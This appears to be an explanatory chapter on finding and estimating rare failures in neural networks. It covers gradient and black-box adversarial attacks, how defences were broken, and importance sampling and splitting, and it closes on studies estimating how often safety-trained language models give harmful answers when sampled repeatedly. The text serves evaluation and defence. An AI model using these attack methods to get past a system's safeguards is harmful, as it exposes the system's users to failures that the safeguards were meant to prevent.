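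Researchers most often measure the distance by the largest change to any pixel, on a scale where black is 0 and full brightness is 1. A budget of 8/255 lets each pixel of an ordinary digital image change by up to 8 of its 256 brightness levels. The permitted images form a box around the photograph, with one dimension for each number in the image. A common alternative is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, which lets a few pixels change a lot if the others barely change.

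### One step along the gradient

Training adjusts a model's weights to lower a *loss* L(x, y), a number that is large when the model does badly on input x with correct label y. An attack keeps the weights fixed and changes the input to raise the loss. The gradient ∇ₓL has one entry per pixel, and the entry's sign shows whether brightening or darkening that pixel raises the loss.

The *fast gradient sign method*, which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) introduced in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, moves every pixel by the full budget in the direction that raises the loss:

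x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(x, y)).

This takes a single gradient computation. To target a particular wrong label t, the attacker instead lowers the loss for t, using x′ = x − ε · sign(∇ₓL(x, t)). In a well-known example of the one-step method, reproduced in the review *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019), a network labels a photograph of a panda "gibbon" after a change too small to notice.

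Goodfellow and colleagues explained why such small changes can matter so much in a linear model, which multiplies each pixel value by a weight and adds the results. If there are n pixel values and the average size of a weight is m, moving every value by ε in the worst direction changes the total by εmn. For a small colour image with 3,072 values, weights of size 0.01 and an ε of 8/255, the total changes by about 0.96, although each value moves by only about 3% of full brightness. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out, and their typical effect is about 0.017, or 55 times smaller. A model can therefore tolerate a lot of random noise and still have adversarial examples.

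Goodfellow and colleagues argued that neural networks are close enough to linear for the same attack to work. They tested a network that misread about 1% of ordinary handwritten digits. After they altered the digits by one gradient step with a budget of 0.25, the network misread 89.4% of them, with an average confidence of 97.6%. That budget is large, but people can still read the altered digits because the originals are almost pure black and white.

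### Many steps and many starts

The gradient describes the loss only near the current input, so one large step can miss a failure that several smaller steps would reach. *Projected gradient descent* recomputes the gradient after each step. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write the step as

xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓL(xₜ, y))).

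The search begins at a random point in the permitted box. At each step, it moves every pixel by α, which is usually smaller than ε. The projection Π then returns any pixel that has left the box to the nearest permitted value. The search ends when the label changes or the steps run out, and it can restart from another random point.

The two-neuron network shows both how this works and how it fails. Let c = 1.98, so that h = 1.98 − ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − ReLU(x₁ − x₂). The permitted box is the whole square, and the search lowers the safety margin h instead of raising a loss. At (0.2, 0.1) both neurons are active and the gradient of h is (−2, 0), so the search increases x₁ and leaves x₂ alone. With steps of 0.25, it proceeds as follows:

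| Step | x₁ | x₂ | Margin h |
|---|---|---|---|
| start | 0.2 | 0.1 | 1.58 |
| 1 | 0.45 | 0.1 | 1.08 |
| 2 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.58 |
| 3 | 0.95 | 0.1 | 0.08 |
| 4 | 1 (projected back from 1.2) | 0.1 | −0.02 |

The fourth step finds a counterexample. Failures occupy about 0.5% of the square, so random guessing would have taken about 200 tries on average.

At (−0.5, 0.1), however, both sums are negative and both neurons output zero. A small change to the input has no effect on h, so the gradient is zero and the search never leaves its starting point. The search stalls this way throughout the triangle where x₁ < −|x₂|, which is a quarter of the square. From the other three quarters, it reaches the right-hand edge and finds a failure. The chance that k independent random starts all stall is therefore 0.25ᵏ, or about one in a thousand for five starts and one in a million for ten.

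That calculation requires the fraction of starts that stall, which nobody knows for a large network. Mądry and colleagues looked for indirect evidence by running the search from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The runs ended far apart in the box but at very similar losses, with no outliers. They conjectured that other gradient-based methods would not find inputs with much higher loss, but accepted that isolated ones might exist.

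Two runs of an attack can end with similar losses but only one wrong label, so restarts may matter even when the losses cluster. In *Using Pre-Training Can Improve Model Robustness and Uncertainty* (2019), an image classifier kept 57.2% accuracy against a 100-step attack without restarts. When an outside researcher, Marius Mosbach, ran the attack with 1,000 restarts, the accuracy was 52.9%. Mosbach used only 1,000 images, so sampling error may account for part of the difference.

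The step size matters too. With steps of 0.01, twenty steps from (0.2, 0.1) take x₁ only to 0.4, far from the failures. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) introduces Auto-PGD, a version of PGD that adjusts its step size automatically. It starts with steps of 2ε to explore the box. At set checkpoints, it halves the step if fewer than three quarters of the recent steps raised the loss, or if the best value has stopped improving, and then resumes from the best input found so far.

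### Choosing a loss

An image classifier gives each label i a score zᵢ and returns the label with the highest score. To turn the scores into probabilities, it computes pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ). The usual training loss, *cross-entropy*, is −log p for the correct label y. Its gradient is

∇ₓL = −(1 − p_y)∇ₓz_y + Σ pᵢ∇ₓzᵢ, summed over the wrong labels.

When the model is very confident in the correct label, 1 − p_y and all the wrong labels' probabilities are close to zero, and so is the gradient. Suppose there are two labels and the correct one's score is higher by 200. The other label's probability is about 10⁻⁸⁷, which standard 32-bit arithmetic rounds to zero, so the gradient is exactly zero and the attack cannot change the input. Dividing both scores by 100 would never change the predicted label, but it would reduce the lead to 2 and raise the other label's probability to about 12%, so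 the attack would work again.

Croce and Hein found this problem in a published classifier that labelled 81.3% of ordinary images correctly. An attack using the cross-entropy loss reduced its accuracy only to 79.7%, while the same attack with a different loss reduced it to 41.2%.

An alternative is the safety margin, which for a classifier is the correct label's score minus the highest other score. The margin reaches zero exactly when another label ties with the correct one. It still depends on the scale of the scores, so Croce and Hein divide it by the gap between the highest and third-highest scores. Multiplying all the scores by a constant doesn't change this ratio.

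Even a perfect optimiser can miss failures if the loss is badly chosen. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) call a loss *consistent* if a higher value always means a stronger attack. They found that many evaluations used inconsistent losses, so the input with the highest loss might not be a failure even when failures existed.

### Searching with outputs alone

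A black-box attacker cannot read the gradient but can estimate it from outputs. In the two-neuron network, h is 1.58 at (0.2, 0.1) and 1.56 at (0.21, 0.1), so the slope along x₁ is −0.02/0.01 = −2. Each input number needs an extra run, so a small colour image needs 3,072 per step. *Square Attack*, a black-box method that Croce and Hein use, avoids these extra runs by trying random changes and keeping those that help.

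Attackers can also compute adversarial examples on a model of their own and try them on the target, because different models often make the same mistakes. These transferred attacks tend to be weaker. A classifier that Mądry and colleagues trained on adversarial examples kept 64% accuracy against transferred attacks and 46% against attacks that used its own gradients.

In *Fast Falsification of Neural Networks using Property Directed Testing*, Das and Mohalik (2021) applied an output-only search to the 45 ACAS Xu networks. Each network takes five inputs (a distance, two angles and two speeds) and scores five pieces of advice for a drone. The system issues the advice with the lowest score (*The Fourth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2023)*, 2023). Property 2 requires that "clear of conflict" never have the highest score, and so never rank last, when the other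 aircraft is distant and much slower.

Their program, FFN, reads the property and chooses an output to push up or down. For property 2, it tries to raise the score of "clear of conflict". It runs the network on 150 random inputs and keeps the best one. Then it picks one of the five input variables at random and narrows its range to exclude the worse samples. It repeats these steps until it finds a counterexample, the ranges become tiny, or 60 seconds pass. Using this score as the loss is not consistent in Tramèr and colleagues' sense, because the score can rise while another stays above it.

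FFN nevertheless found a counterexample in all 51 cases where the verifier NNENUM reported one. These were 43 of the 45 networks for property 2, three networks each for properties 3 and 4, and the single network tested for each of properties 7 and 8. Das and Mohalik compared running times on 43 of the 51 cases. FFN was faster than NNENUM on 40 and faster than another verifier, Neurify, on 41. In one case, FFN took half a second, Neurify 6 seconds and NNENUM 50 seconds.

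The comparison favours FFN in two ways. It includes only the problems on which FFN succeeded in more than 90 of 100 runs, so it leaves out the eight where FFN failed most often. The verifiers were also doing more work, since they can prove safety as well as find failures. For property 1, NNENUM proved all 45 networks safe, while FFN found no failures, which does not establish that the networks are safe.

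Many of the failures were also easy to find. For properties 3 and 4, the first random input was a counterexample. In 25 of the 43 timed cases, FFN needed fewer than 150 samples on average, so it usually succeeded within its first batch, before the guidance had any effect. The guidance mattered more in the difficult cases, one of which took almost 70,000 samples.

Gradients are harder to use on text, even for an attacker who can read them. A language model converts each token into a list of numbers, and the gradient describes the effect of changing those numbers very slightly. But the slightly changed list corresponds to no token, so the attacker has to replace one token with another, which changes the numbers by much more. The gradient can be misleading over such a distance. In the two-neuron network, it is zero at (−1, 0), which suggests that moving to (1, 0) would change nothing, but the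 move lowers the margin by 2. The gradient is therefore only a rough guide to which replacement would cause a failure. For language models too, stronger searches adapted to a particular defence have overturned reports of robustness.

### Gradient masking

Between about 2014 and 2020, researchers published many defences for image classifiers, and many of these appeared to work only because the original tests used weak attacks. A common cause was *gradient masking*, in which a defence deprives the attack of useful gradients without removing the failures.

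Suppose a designer tries to protect the two-neuron network by rounding each input to the nearest 0.1 before the network receives it. A tiny change to the input now usually has no effect, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere and projected gradient descent stalls from every starting point. But the network still fails at (1, 0), and it now fails wherever x₁ is at least 0.95, because rounding turns those values into 1. The failing share of the square rises from 0.5% to 2.5%. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) makes the general point that a defence can make an attack fail without reducing the number of inputs that would break the model.

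Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference. All nine were supposed to withstand an attacker with full access to the model, but none came with a proof that it would. Seven relied on masked gradients. Athalye and colleagues broke six of these completely and one partially, using the same perturbation budgets as the original papers. Four of the seven, when used alone, left the classifier with 0% accuracy under attack. The other two defences trained the model on attacks, and the better of them kept 47% accuracy.

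Athalye and colleagues used a different remedy for each kind of masking. Where a defence included a step without a useful gradient, such as rounding, they ran the real step forwards but replaced it with a smooth approximation when computing the gradient. For the rounded two-neuron network, the attacker can treat rounding as if it left the input unchanged. The gradient at (0.2, 0.1) is then (−2, 0) again, and the search finds the failure. Where a defence altered the input at random, the researchers averaged the gradient over many random draws. Where a defence ran a long optimisation loop that made the gradients vanish or explode, they rewrote the problem in other variables to avoid the loop.

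They also listed five warning signs:

- A one-step attack does better than a many-step attack.
- A black-box attack does better than a white-box attack.
- Random sampling finds failures that the gradient attack misses.
- A larger perturbation budget does not increase the attack's success.
- Even an unlimited budget does not bring the model's accuracy to zero.

The rounded network shows the third sign. Some researchers took the absence of all five signs as proof that a defence was genuine, but Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) warn in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* that the signs miss some cases of masking.

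According to Tramèr and colleagues, the share of defence papers that tested against *adaptive attacks*, meaning attacks designed for the particular defence, rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. Yet when they attacked thirteen recent defences from leading conferences, they broke every one, even though almost all had been tested against adaptive attacks before publication. They needed no new techniques, and their attacks were simpler than those in the original papers. In many of the original evaluations, researchers had reused an attack that broke an earlier defence, without considering how to change it for the new one.

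Tramèr and colleagues chose the thirteen defences to illustrate different ideas, so the result doesn't give a failure rate for all published defences. But it shows that careful researchers who set out to break their own defence can miss failures that others find with existing tools. The developers of twelve of the defences accepted that the new attacks worked, and the remaining team did not reply.

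One of the thirteen, k-Winners-Take-All, replaces ReLU with a function that keeps only the largest few values in each layer and sets the rest to zero. A small change in the input can change which values are kept, so the output changes abruptly and the gradient is of little use. Its developers reported 52.4% accuracy under attack. Croce and Hein's black-box Square Attack reduced this to 20.4%. It outperformed all three gradient-based attacks they tried, which is the second warning sign, and one of those three found no failures at all.

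### AutoAttack and RobustBench

Croce and Hein wanted a standard test that did not depend on the skill or persistence of the person running it. *AutoAttack* runs four attacks with fixed settings and counts an image as a failure if any of them succeeds. The first two are versions of Auto-PGD. One uses cross-entropy, and the other uses the scale-free ratio and targets nine wrong labels in turn. The third attack looks for the smallest change that alters the label. The fourth, Square Attack, runs the model 5,000 times per image and still works when the gradients are useless.

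The variety matters because any one attack can fail badly. One classifier kept 89.5% accuracy under the cross-entropy attack but 0% under the attack using the ratio. Croce and Hein tested AutoAttack on 49 published models that had no random components. For 48 of them, accuracy was lower than the original papers had reported. The gap was more than 10 percentage points for 13 models and more than 30 for eight. On the remaining model, AutoAttack came within 0.03 points of an attack that used 180 restarts and much more computation.

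*Automated Discovery of Adaptive Attacks on Adversarial Defenses* (2021) suggests that designing adaptive attacks can be partly automated, although Tramèr and colleagues argued that it cannot, because each defence needs its own attack. The paper's program combines known attack components, searching for a combination that suits each defence. On 10 of 24 defences, it produced between 3.0% and 50.8% more adversarial examples than AutoAttack, and on the rest it did about as well or better. A model's accuracy under AutoAttack is therefore an upper limit on its true accuracy under attack, and Croce and Hein themselves offer AutoAttack as a minimum test.

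The public leaderboard RobustBench ranks models by their accuracy under AutoAttack. It also welcomes results from adaptive attacks, in case developers tune their defences to AutoAttack. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, who run the leaderboard, say it generally accepts only models that have usable gradients, involve no randomness and contain no optimisation loop. Standard attacks are most likely to give misleading results on the kinds of defence these rules exclude, so a good AutoAttack score is better evidence of robustness for a listed model than for one that would not qualify.

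In September 2026, *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* still described AutoAttack as the standard tool. The most popular ranking uses CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255. Bunzel (2026) counted 98 models in it for *VanillaBench*, none of them published after 2024. The leader, MeanSparse, labels 93.6% of unaltered images correctly and 75.28% under attack. Croce and colleagues' own list of downloadable models gives MeanSparse 73.10%, slightly behind another model at 73.71%. Either figure is a considerable improvement since 2017. Mądry and colleagues' classifier scores 44% under AutoAttack, and an undefended network scores 0%. But the best models still fail on roughly a quarter of the images.

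Some of these failures reflect a flaw in the test rather than in the model. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) reports a small experiment in which people gave the original label to only about 90% of AutoAttack's images, because the rest had changed so much that the label no longer fitted. Requiring a model to give the same label to every image within 8/255 of the original is therefore wrong for some photographs, and a perfect score would not be desirable.

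### Whether tiny perturbations matter

Critics object that ordinary use never alters thousands of pixels in exactly the worst direction. In *Risk Assessment for Machine Learning Models*, Schwerdtner, Greßner and colleagues (2020) point out that realistic disturbances such as rain, shadows and rotation usually exceed a small limit on how much each pixel may change. They argue that a very damaging disturbance that almost never occurs deserves less attention than a milder one that occurs regularly.

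Models that resist tiny perturbations can also be worse at handling other kinds of image corruption. Croce and colleagues tested four CIFAR-10 models on images with heavy simulated fog. The ordinary model labelled 74.4% correctly, while the three models trained to resist attacks labelled between 22.0% and 38.8% correctly. Such training helps on average across the types of corruption in that test set, but a buyer who chose a camera system by its RobustBench rank could still get one that performs much worse in fog.

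Defenders of these tests reply that some people do look for the worst direction. Someone who wants a car to misread a road sign can search for pixel changes that cause the error instead of waiting for them to occur by chance. Schwerdtner and colleagues account for this by including deliberate attacks among their scenarios, such as a 0.1% chance that somebody has tampered with a street sign.

Small budgets also make failures easy to recognise. Goodfellow and colleagues note that an ordinary digital image discards any detail finer than 1/255 of full brightness. A change smaller than that cannot affect the correct answer, so no person has to check the altered image. A model that changes its answer anyway is relying on something other than what determines the correct answer. This argument is weaker for a budget of 8/255, where the correct label occasionally changes.

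The objection shows that accuracy under tiny perturbations is a poor measure of overall risk. It is a weaker argument against using gradient attacks to search for failures, because the searcher can choose a different set of permitted inputs. The same search can vary the angle of a camera or the density of simulated fog if the simulator supplies gradients. A search that uses only outputs does not need them. In the ACAS Xu tests, the inputs were the distances, angles and speeds of aircraft, and the permitted ranges covered whole classes of encounters.

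## Monte Carlo sampling and rare failures

A gradient attack can find a failure in a few steps, but it does not measure how often the system would fail in use. *Monte Carlo sampling* estimates this rate by drawing inputs at random from the operating distribution, running the system on each and counting the failures. It requires only a pass or fail result from each run, not gradients or a safety margin. However, a well-designed system fails rarely, so plain sampling may use all the available runs without finding a failure.

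### Counting failures

If k of n runs fail, the Monte Carlo estimate of the failure probability P is

P̂ = k/n.

The estimate is *unbiased*, which means that its average over many repetitions equals P. Its typical error, as a fraction of P, is

√((1 − P)/(nP)).

When P is small, the relative standard error is close to one divided by the square root of nP, the expected number of failures. An error of 10% therefore takes about 100 failures, however many runs that takes. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, used reference probabilities as low as one in a billion, which came from 2³² runs (about 4.3 billion). At that probability, the runs would produce only about four failures, so the typical error is 48%.

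The formula doesn't contain the number of input variables, so sampling a system with 3,072 inputs takes no more runs than sampling one with two, provided they fail equally often. A proof that cuts the input set into boxes can take more work as the number of inputs grows.

For the two-neuron network with c = 1.5 and all inputs in the square equally likely, 14.1% of samples fail. Twenty samples give a 95% chance of finding at least one failure, and about 600 give an estimate of the failure rate with a 10% relative error. With c = 1.98, only 0.5% of samples fail, and the required sample sizes rise to about 600 and 20,000. The gradient search found a failure of the c = 1.98 network in four steps, but it does not show that the c = 1.5 network fails 28 times as often.

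A failure probability depends on both the system and its operating distribution. Suppose the inputs to the second network are normally distributed around (0, 0), with a standard deviation of 0.25 in each direction. The same inputs cause failures as before, but the failure probability drops from 0.5% to about 6 in a million. If a sample of n inputs contains no failures, the estimate is zero, but the failure probability P could be as high as about 3/n at 95% confidence.

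### Importance sampling

*Importance sampling* draws inputs from a different distribution q, the *proposal*, under which failures are more common. It then corrects for the change by giving each input the weight w(x) = p(x)/q(x), where p is the operating distribution. The estimate is

P̂ = (1/n) Σ w(x) · 1{x causes a failure},

summed over the n inputs drawn from q. If the proposal makes a certain failure 20 times as likely as it is in real use, each occurrence counts for a twentieth. The estimate is unbiased provided q gives some probability to every failure that can occur under p.

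In the network with c = 1.98, all the failures lie near the right-hand edge of the square. Suitable inputs can therefore be drawn by a proposal that samples uniformly from the strip where x₁ is at least 0.9. The strip is 5% of the square, so every weight is 0.05. About 10% of the strip fails, so 1,000 samples might contain 100 failures, which gives an estimate of 0.05 × 100/1,000 = 0.5%. The typical relative error is 9%, compared with 44% for 1,000 plain samples.

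The best possible proposal draws only failures, in proportion to how often they occur in real use:

q*(x) = p(x) · 1{x causes a failure} / P.

Every weight then equals P, so a single sample would give the right answer. But the formula for q* contains P, which is unknown, and drawing from q* requires knowing which inputs fail. For the two-neuron network, q* is the uniform distribution over the failing region, and an assessor who could write that down could also calculate the region's area. In practice, the assessor looks for a proposal that resembles q* and is easy to sample.

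### The cross-entropy method

The *cross-entropy method* searches for such a proposal within a family of simple distributions, such as bell curves with an adjustable centre and width. It tries to find the adjustable numbers, θ, that maximise the average of log q_θ(x) over failures x drawn from q*. This average is higher when the proposal makes those failures more probable. Delecki, Katz and Kochenderfer (2024), in *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals*, call this a chicken-and-egg problem, because fitting the proposal requires samples from the distribution it is meant to approximate.

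The usual solution is to move the proposal toward the failures in stages, using the safety margin. In each round, the method draws samples from the current proposal, keeps the 10% with the lowest margins, and refits the proposal to these, weighting each by p(x)/q(x). Once at least 10% of the samples are failures, it refits to the failures alone and uses this final proposal for an importance-sampling estimate.

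For the network with c = 1.98, let the family be all strips from some value of x₁ to the right-hand edge. With enough samples in each round, the method proceeds as follows:

| Round | Current strip starts at x₁ = | Keep margins up to | Refitted strip starts at x₁ = |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1 (the whole square) | 0.35 | 0.63 |
| 2 | 0.63 | 0.05 | 0.93 |
| 3 | 0.93 | 0 | 0.98 |

Half of the final strip fails, and 1,000 samples from it give a typical error of 3%. With limited samples, however, the strip's fitted edge will fall slightly too far to the right and cut off slivers of the failing region. Bell shapes avoid this because they have no edge.

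### A confident wrong estimate

Now suppose the proposal covers only the upper half of the first strip, where x₁ is at least 0.9 and x₂ is positive. Each weight is 0.025 and 10% of samples still fail, so the estimate is 0.25%, half the true value. The error estimated from the spread of the samples is still 9%, and more samples will only shrink it, because no sample comes from the lower half to show that it also contains failures.

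Giving the lower half of the strip a tiny share of the samples makes the estimate unbiased again but hardly more useful, because almost no single estimate is close to the true value. If one sample in 1,000 comes from the lower half, a failure there has a weight of 25. About 90% of sets of 1,000 samples contain no such failure and give an estimate of about 0.25%. Most of the others contain one, which raises the estimate to about 2.75%, more than five times the true value.

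Delecki and colleagues observed this kind of error in a simulated pendulum that a controller balances against random forces. The pendulum can fall to the left or the right, and does so in about 2 of every 100,000 simulations. The cross-entropy method settled on a proposal that pushed in only one direction. Over ten trials of 50,000 simulations each, its estimates were on average 54% too low, with a spread of only 5 percentage points. Plain Monte Carlo estimates were on average 39% too low, with a spread of 99 points, because a trial of that size produces only about one failure on average. Judging the two methods by how well their trials agreed would therefore favor the cross-entropy method, even though its estimates were wrong in every trial.

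Drawing some samples from the operating distribution, p, is a partial safeguard. If a tenth of the samples come from p, no weight can exceed 10, which limits how much a single failure can distort the estimate. But if the other samples miss a group of failures, the samples from p will include it only as often as plain sampling would.

### Multilevel splitting

*Multilevel splitting* needs no family of proposals. It breaks one rare event into a series of more common ones. If L₁ > L₂ > … > 0 are decreasing levels of the safety margin h, then

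P(h ≤ 0) = P(h ≤ L₁) × P(h ≤ L₂ given h ≤ L₁) × …

and so on down to zero. The adaptive version chooses the levels as it goes:

1. Draw a population of inputs from the operating distribution and compute their margins.
2. Set the level so that a fixed share of the population, such as a tenth, is at or below it.
3. Discard the other inputs and replace them with copies of the survivors.
4. Move each copy by a series of small random changes, rejecting any change that takes the margin back above the level. A further acceptance rule keeps the inputs in the proportions in which the operating distribution would produce them.
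5. Repeat from step 2 until the level reaches zero, then multiply the shares together.

In the network with c = 1.98, 17.3% of the square has a margin of at most 0.58. Of that region, 17.9% has a margin of at most 0.1, and 16.3% of this smaller region fails. Multiplying these fractions gives a failure rate of 0.5% over the whole square, although no stage involves an event rarer than one in seven.

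The advantage grows as failures become rarer. Nine stages, each with a tenth of the inputs surviving, reach a probability of one in a billion. If the copies became fully independent of each other, an error of 10% would take about 8,000 inputs per stage, or 73,000 in all, compared with 100 billion for plain sampling. Each random change in step 4 requires another run, but making too few changes leaves the population full of near-duplicates. If all the survivors of an early stage lie near one group of failures, the later stages may never reach another, and the estimate will be too low for the same reason as the pendulum's.

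Parulekar and Liu credit Webb and colleagues with bringing the adaptive method to neural networks in 2019. Webb and colleagues used it to estimate how often image classifiers mislabel images, moving the copies by random steps in the space of images.

### Learning to predict failures

Both methods need a margin to guide them, but some tests return only pass or fail. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018), in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, replaced the margin with a neural network that predicts the chance of failure from a test's starting conditions. The network has to learn from examples of failure, and a finished agent rarely fails, so they trained it on records from the agent's training, when earlier, weaker versions failed much more often.

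Researchers at DeepMind tested a failure predictor in two simulated domains. In one, an agent drove a car around randomly generated tracks, and any collision with a wall was a failure. In the other, an agent controlled a humanoid body that had to stay standing. To search for a failure, their program drew many starting conditions from the operating distribution, ran the agent only on the one with the highest predicted chance of failure, and repeated this until the agent failed. Checking a starting condition with the predictor takes far less computation than simulating it.

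The median results over five agents in each domain were:

| Domain | Runs to find a failure, random sampling | Runs with the predictor | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving | 1,000 | 5 | 198 times |
| Humanoid | 110,000 | 33 | 3,100 times |

Training the humanoid agent took fewer than 300,000 runs, and even that many random tests would have had less than a 95% chance of finding a failure. The guided search reduced the time needed by a smaller factor than the number of tests. On the humanoid, random search took 77 hours on average and the guided search took 6 minutes. Training the predictor took another 70 minutes, so the whole process was about 61 times faster than random search.

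The gains were smaller for estimating the failure probability, because the samples have to represent all the failures, not just the easiest to find. In these experiments, the same starting conditions can lead to a failure in one run and not in the next. If p(x) is the probability of starting from x and f(x) is the chance of failure from there, the best proposal distribution is proportional to p(x)√f(x). A start that fails 100 times as often as another, equally common one should appear only 10 times as often in the sample. To get within a factor of three of the true probability with 95% confidence, the guided method needed 750 driving runs where plain sampling needed 11,000, a 14-fold reduction. For the humanoid, it needed 15,000 instead of 510,000, a 34-fold reduction.

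The approach assumes that the finished agent fails in much the same situations as its weaker predecessors. If training has removed those failures and left or created others, the search will focus on the wrong situations and the estimate is likely to be too low. Uesato and colleagues suggest also running plain sampling, which at most doubles the computation, and using its estimate whenever it finds at least several failures. They also tried rerunning the starting conditions that had caused failures in training. That helped with most of the humanoid agents, but one agent had learned to handle all of those cases and still failed in others.

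*Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems* (Moss, Kochenderfer and colleagues, 2023) fits a predictor to the finished system itself, one batch of runs at a time. The predictor is a Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts the result of each untested input and estimates how uncertain that prediction is. Each round tests three inputs: one where the prediction is most uncertain, one on the predicted boundary between safe and failing inputs, and one drawn from the predicted failures. The model is then refitted with the results. To estimate the probability of failure, the method uses the model in place of the system and adds up the probabilities that each input predicted to fail will occur in operation.

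Moss and colleagues applied this to a neural network that detects runways in camera images for an autonomous cargo aircraft, varying the approach angle and the distance to the runway in a flight simulator. The network missed the runway in 571 of 999 runs. The estimated failure probability was only 0.58%, because the search concentrated on failures and the estimate corrects for that. Plain sampling would have found about six failures in the same number of runs. They stress that the estimate depends heavily on the operating distribution, which they assumed rather than fitted to flight records. They also varied only two inputs, and the grid they used for the final sum would be impractical with many more.

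All three kinds of test input mattered. On an artificial problem with two separate failing regions, choosing only inputs on the predicted boundary gave an error of 94%, compared with 4% for the full method. A search that only refines the boundary of the first failing region it finds can miss the second.

When the searcher chooses a disturbance at every step of a simulation, the weight of a run is the product of the ratios p/q at each step. A ratio of 1.05 at each of 200 steps multiplies to about 17,000, so a few runs can dominate the estimate. To address this, Delecki and colleagues made the proposal depend on the current state of the simulation. In the pendulum test, their trained proposal pushed the pendulum further in whichever direction it was already leaning, so it covered both kinds of fall. Its average error was 4% in this test and between 2% and 6% in three harder tests involving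 a pedestrian crossing, two aircraft and an F-16 fighter pulling out of a dive. Other methods, such as tree search, build a sequence of disturbances step by step to find failures without estimating their probability.

### Rare outputs of language models

Even tiny failure probabilities matter for a widely used language model. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, cite a report that ChatGPT receives more than 2.5 billion messages a day. At that volume, a failure with a one-in-a-million chance per message would occur about 2,500 times a day.

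Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, studied a simplified version of the problem, estimating how often a small language model would choose a particular next token when given random texts from a stated distribution. They measured token probabilities with 2³² runs per model and distribution, then selected tokens with probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. They allowed each estimation method 2¹⁶ (65,536) runs, too few for plain sampling to find most of these tokens even once.

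Two of the methods used importance sampling, with gradients to find input tokens that would make the target more likely. A third, *quadratic logit decomposition*, needed no example of the rare output. It recorded the model's internal state just before the output on many ordinary inputs and split each state into two parts, one along a direction that favours the target token and one containing the rest. It then combined every first part with every second part. With 65,536 of each, this gave about 4.3 billion artificial states, and the estimate was the share of them that would produce the target. The method assumes that the two parts vary independently, which may be false.

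Importance sampling gave better results, but Wu and Hilton remained interested in the other approach because importance sampling works only if it can find inputs that cause the rare output. They give the example of a model that computes a cryptographic hash, a kind of scrambled code. No feasible search will find an input that produces a chosen code, but treating the codes as random immediately gives the probability.

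Wu and Hilton ranked the methods after adjusting the estimates with a curve fitted to the true probabilities, which would not be available in practice. They did this partly because some estimates were zero and their scoring rule could not handle zeros. Parulekar and Liu scored the raw estimates on the same models and found that importance sampling often gave zero for the rarest tokens, while quadratic logit decomposition tended to give estimates that were too high. They added a version of multilevel splitting that changes the model's internal states instead of its input text, because text cannot change by arbitrarily small steps. This method was less biased than quadratic logit decomposition, but its errors varied more from token to token. An assessor who considers underestimates much worse than overestimates would still do better with quadratic logit decomposition. The splitting method can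 also settle on internal states that no text produces, and so count failures that cannot occur.

All these experiments used models with one to four layers, independently drawn input tokens, and one output token. A harmful answer is usually much longer, and a model that samples its output may refuse a request thousands of times before it complies. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) therefore kept the request fixed and estimated the probability of a harmful answer. They put 313 harmful requests to five models with safety training. When Llama-3.1-8B always chose its most likely next token, it answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully. When they sampled 10,000 answers to each request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of the requests.

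To avoid sampling so many answers, Angell and colleagues used importance sampling with a modified copy of the model that was more likely to comply. They used the cross-entropy method to choose how strongly to modify it, and mixed in the original model so that every answer the original could give remained possible. The estimates generally agreed with those from plain sampling but used 10 to 20 times fewer samples. The method needs access to the model's weights, and it relies on another language model to decide which answers are harmful. Some of its estimates, such as 5 × 10⁻¹², are far too small to check against the plain-sampling estimates, which came from only 10,000 samples per request.

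Liu and colleagues' method, *weighted ensemble*, needs no modified model. It is a form of splitting in which the original model writes many answers in parallel, all starting with equal weight. At several points, the method uses the model's internal state to group the unfinished answers by how likely they seem to turn harmful, and gives each group about the same number of places. If two answers that seem relatively likely to turn harmful form a group with a combined weight of 0.02 and ten places, the method fills those places with copies, each with a weight of 0.002, and the model continues each copy separately. The estimate is the total weight of the answers that end up harmful. Liu and colleagues proved that it is unbiased however the answers are grouped, but poor grouping makes it vary more, so a single estimate can still be far from the truth. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*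 (2026) offers a broader framework that also covers how rare outputs differ from typical ones.

### Forecasting from small tests

Knowing the risk of one request is not enough to predict what will happen across millions of different ones. Angell and colleagues found that rewording a request could change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. A test of 1,000 requests will probably not include the most dangerous of the next 100,000.

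Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, estimate how dangerous that request will be. For each test request, they measure the *elicitation probability* p, which is the probability that the model's answer shows the unwanted behaviour. They convert it into a score,

ψ = −log(−log p),

which rises as p rises. A result from extreme value theory, the statistics of maximums, suggests that for many distributions the highest scores follow a simple pattern. If S(ψ) is the share of requests that score above ψ, then for high scores

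log S(ψ) = aψ + b,

where a is negative. Jones and colleagues fit this straight line to the ten highest scores in the test. Among n requests, the highest score should be near the value that a share 1/n of requests exceed. Setting S to 1/n and solving gives

Q(n) = −(log n + b)/a,

and the forecast elicitation probability is exp(−exp(−Q(n))).

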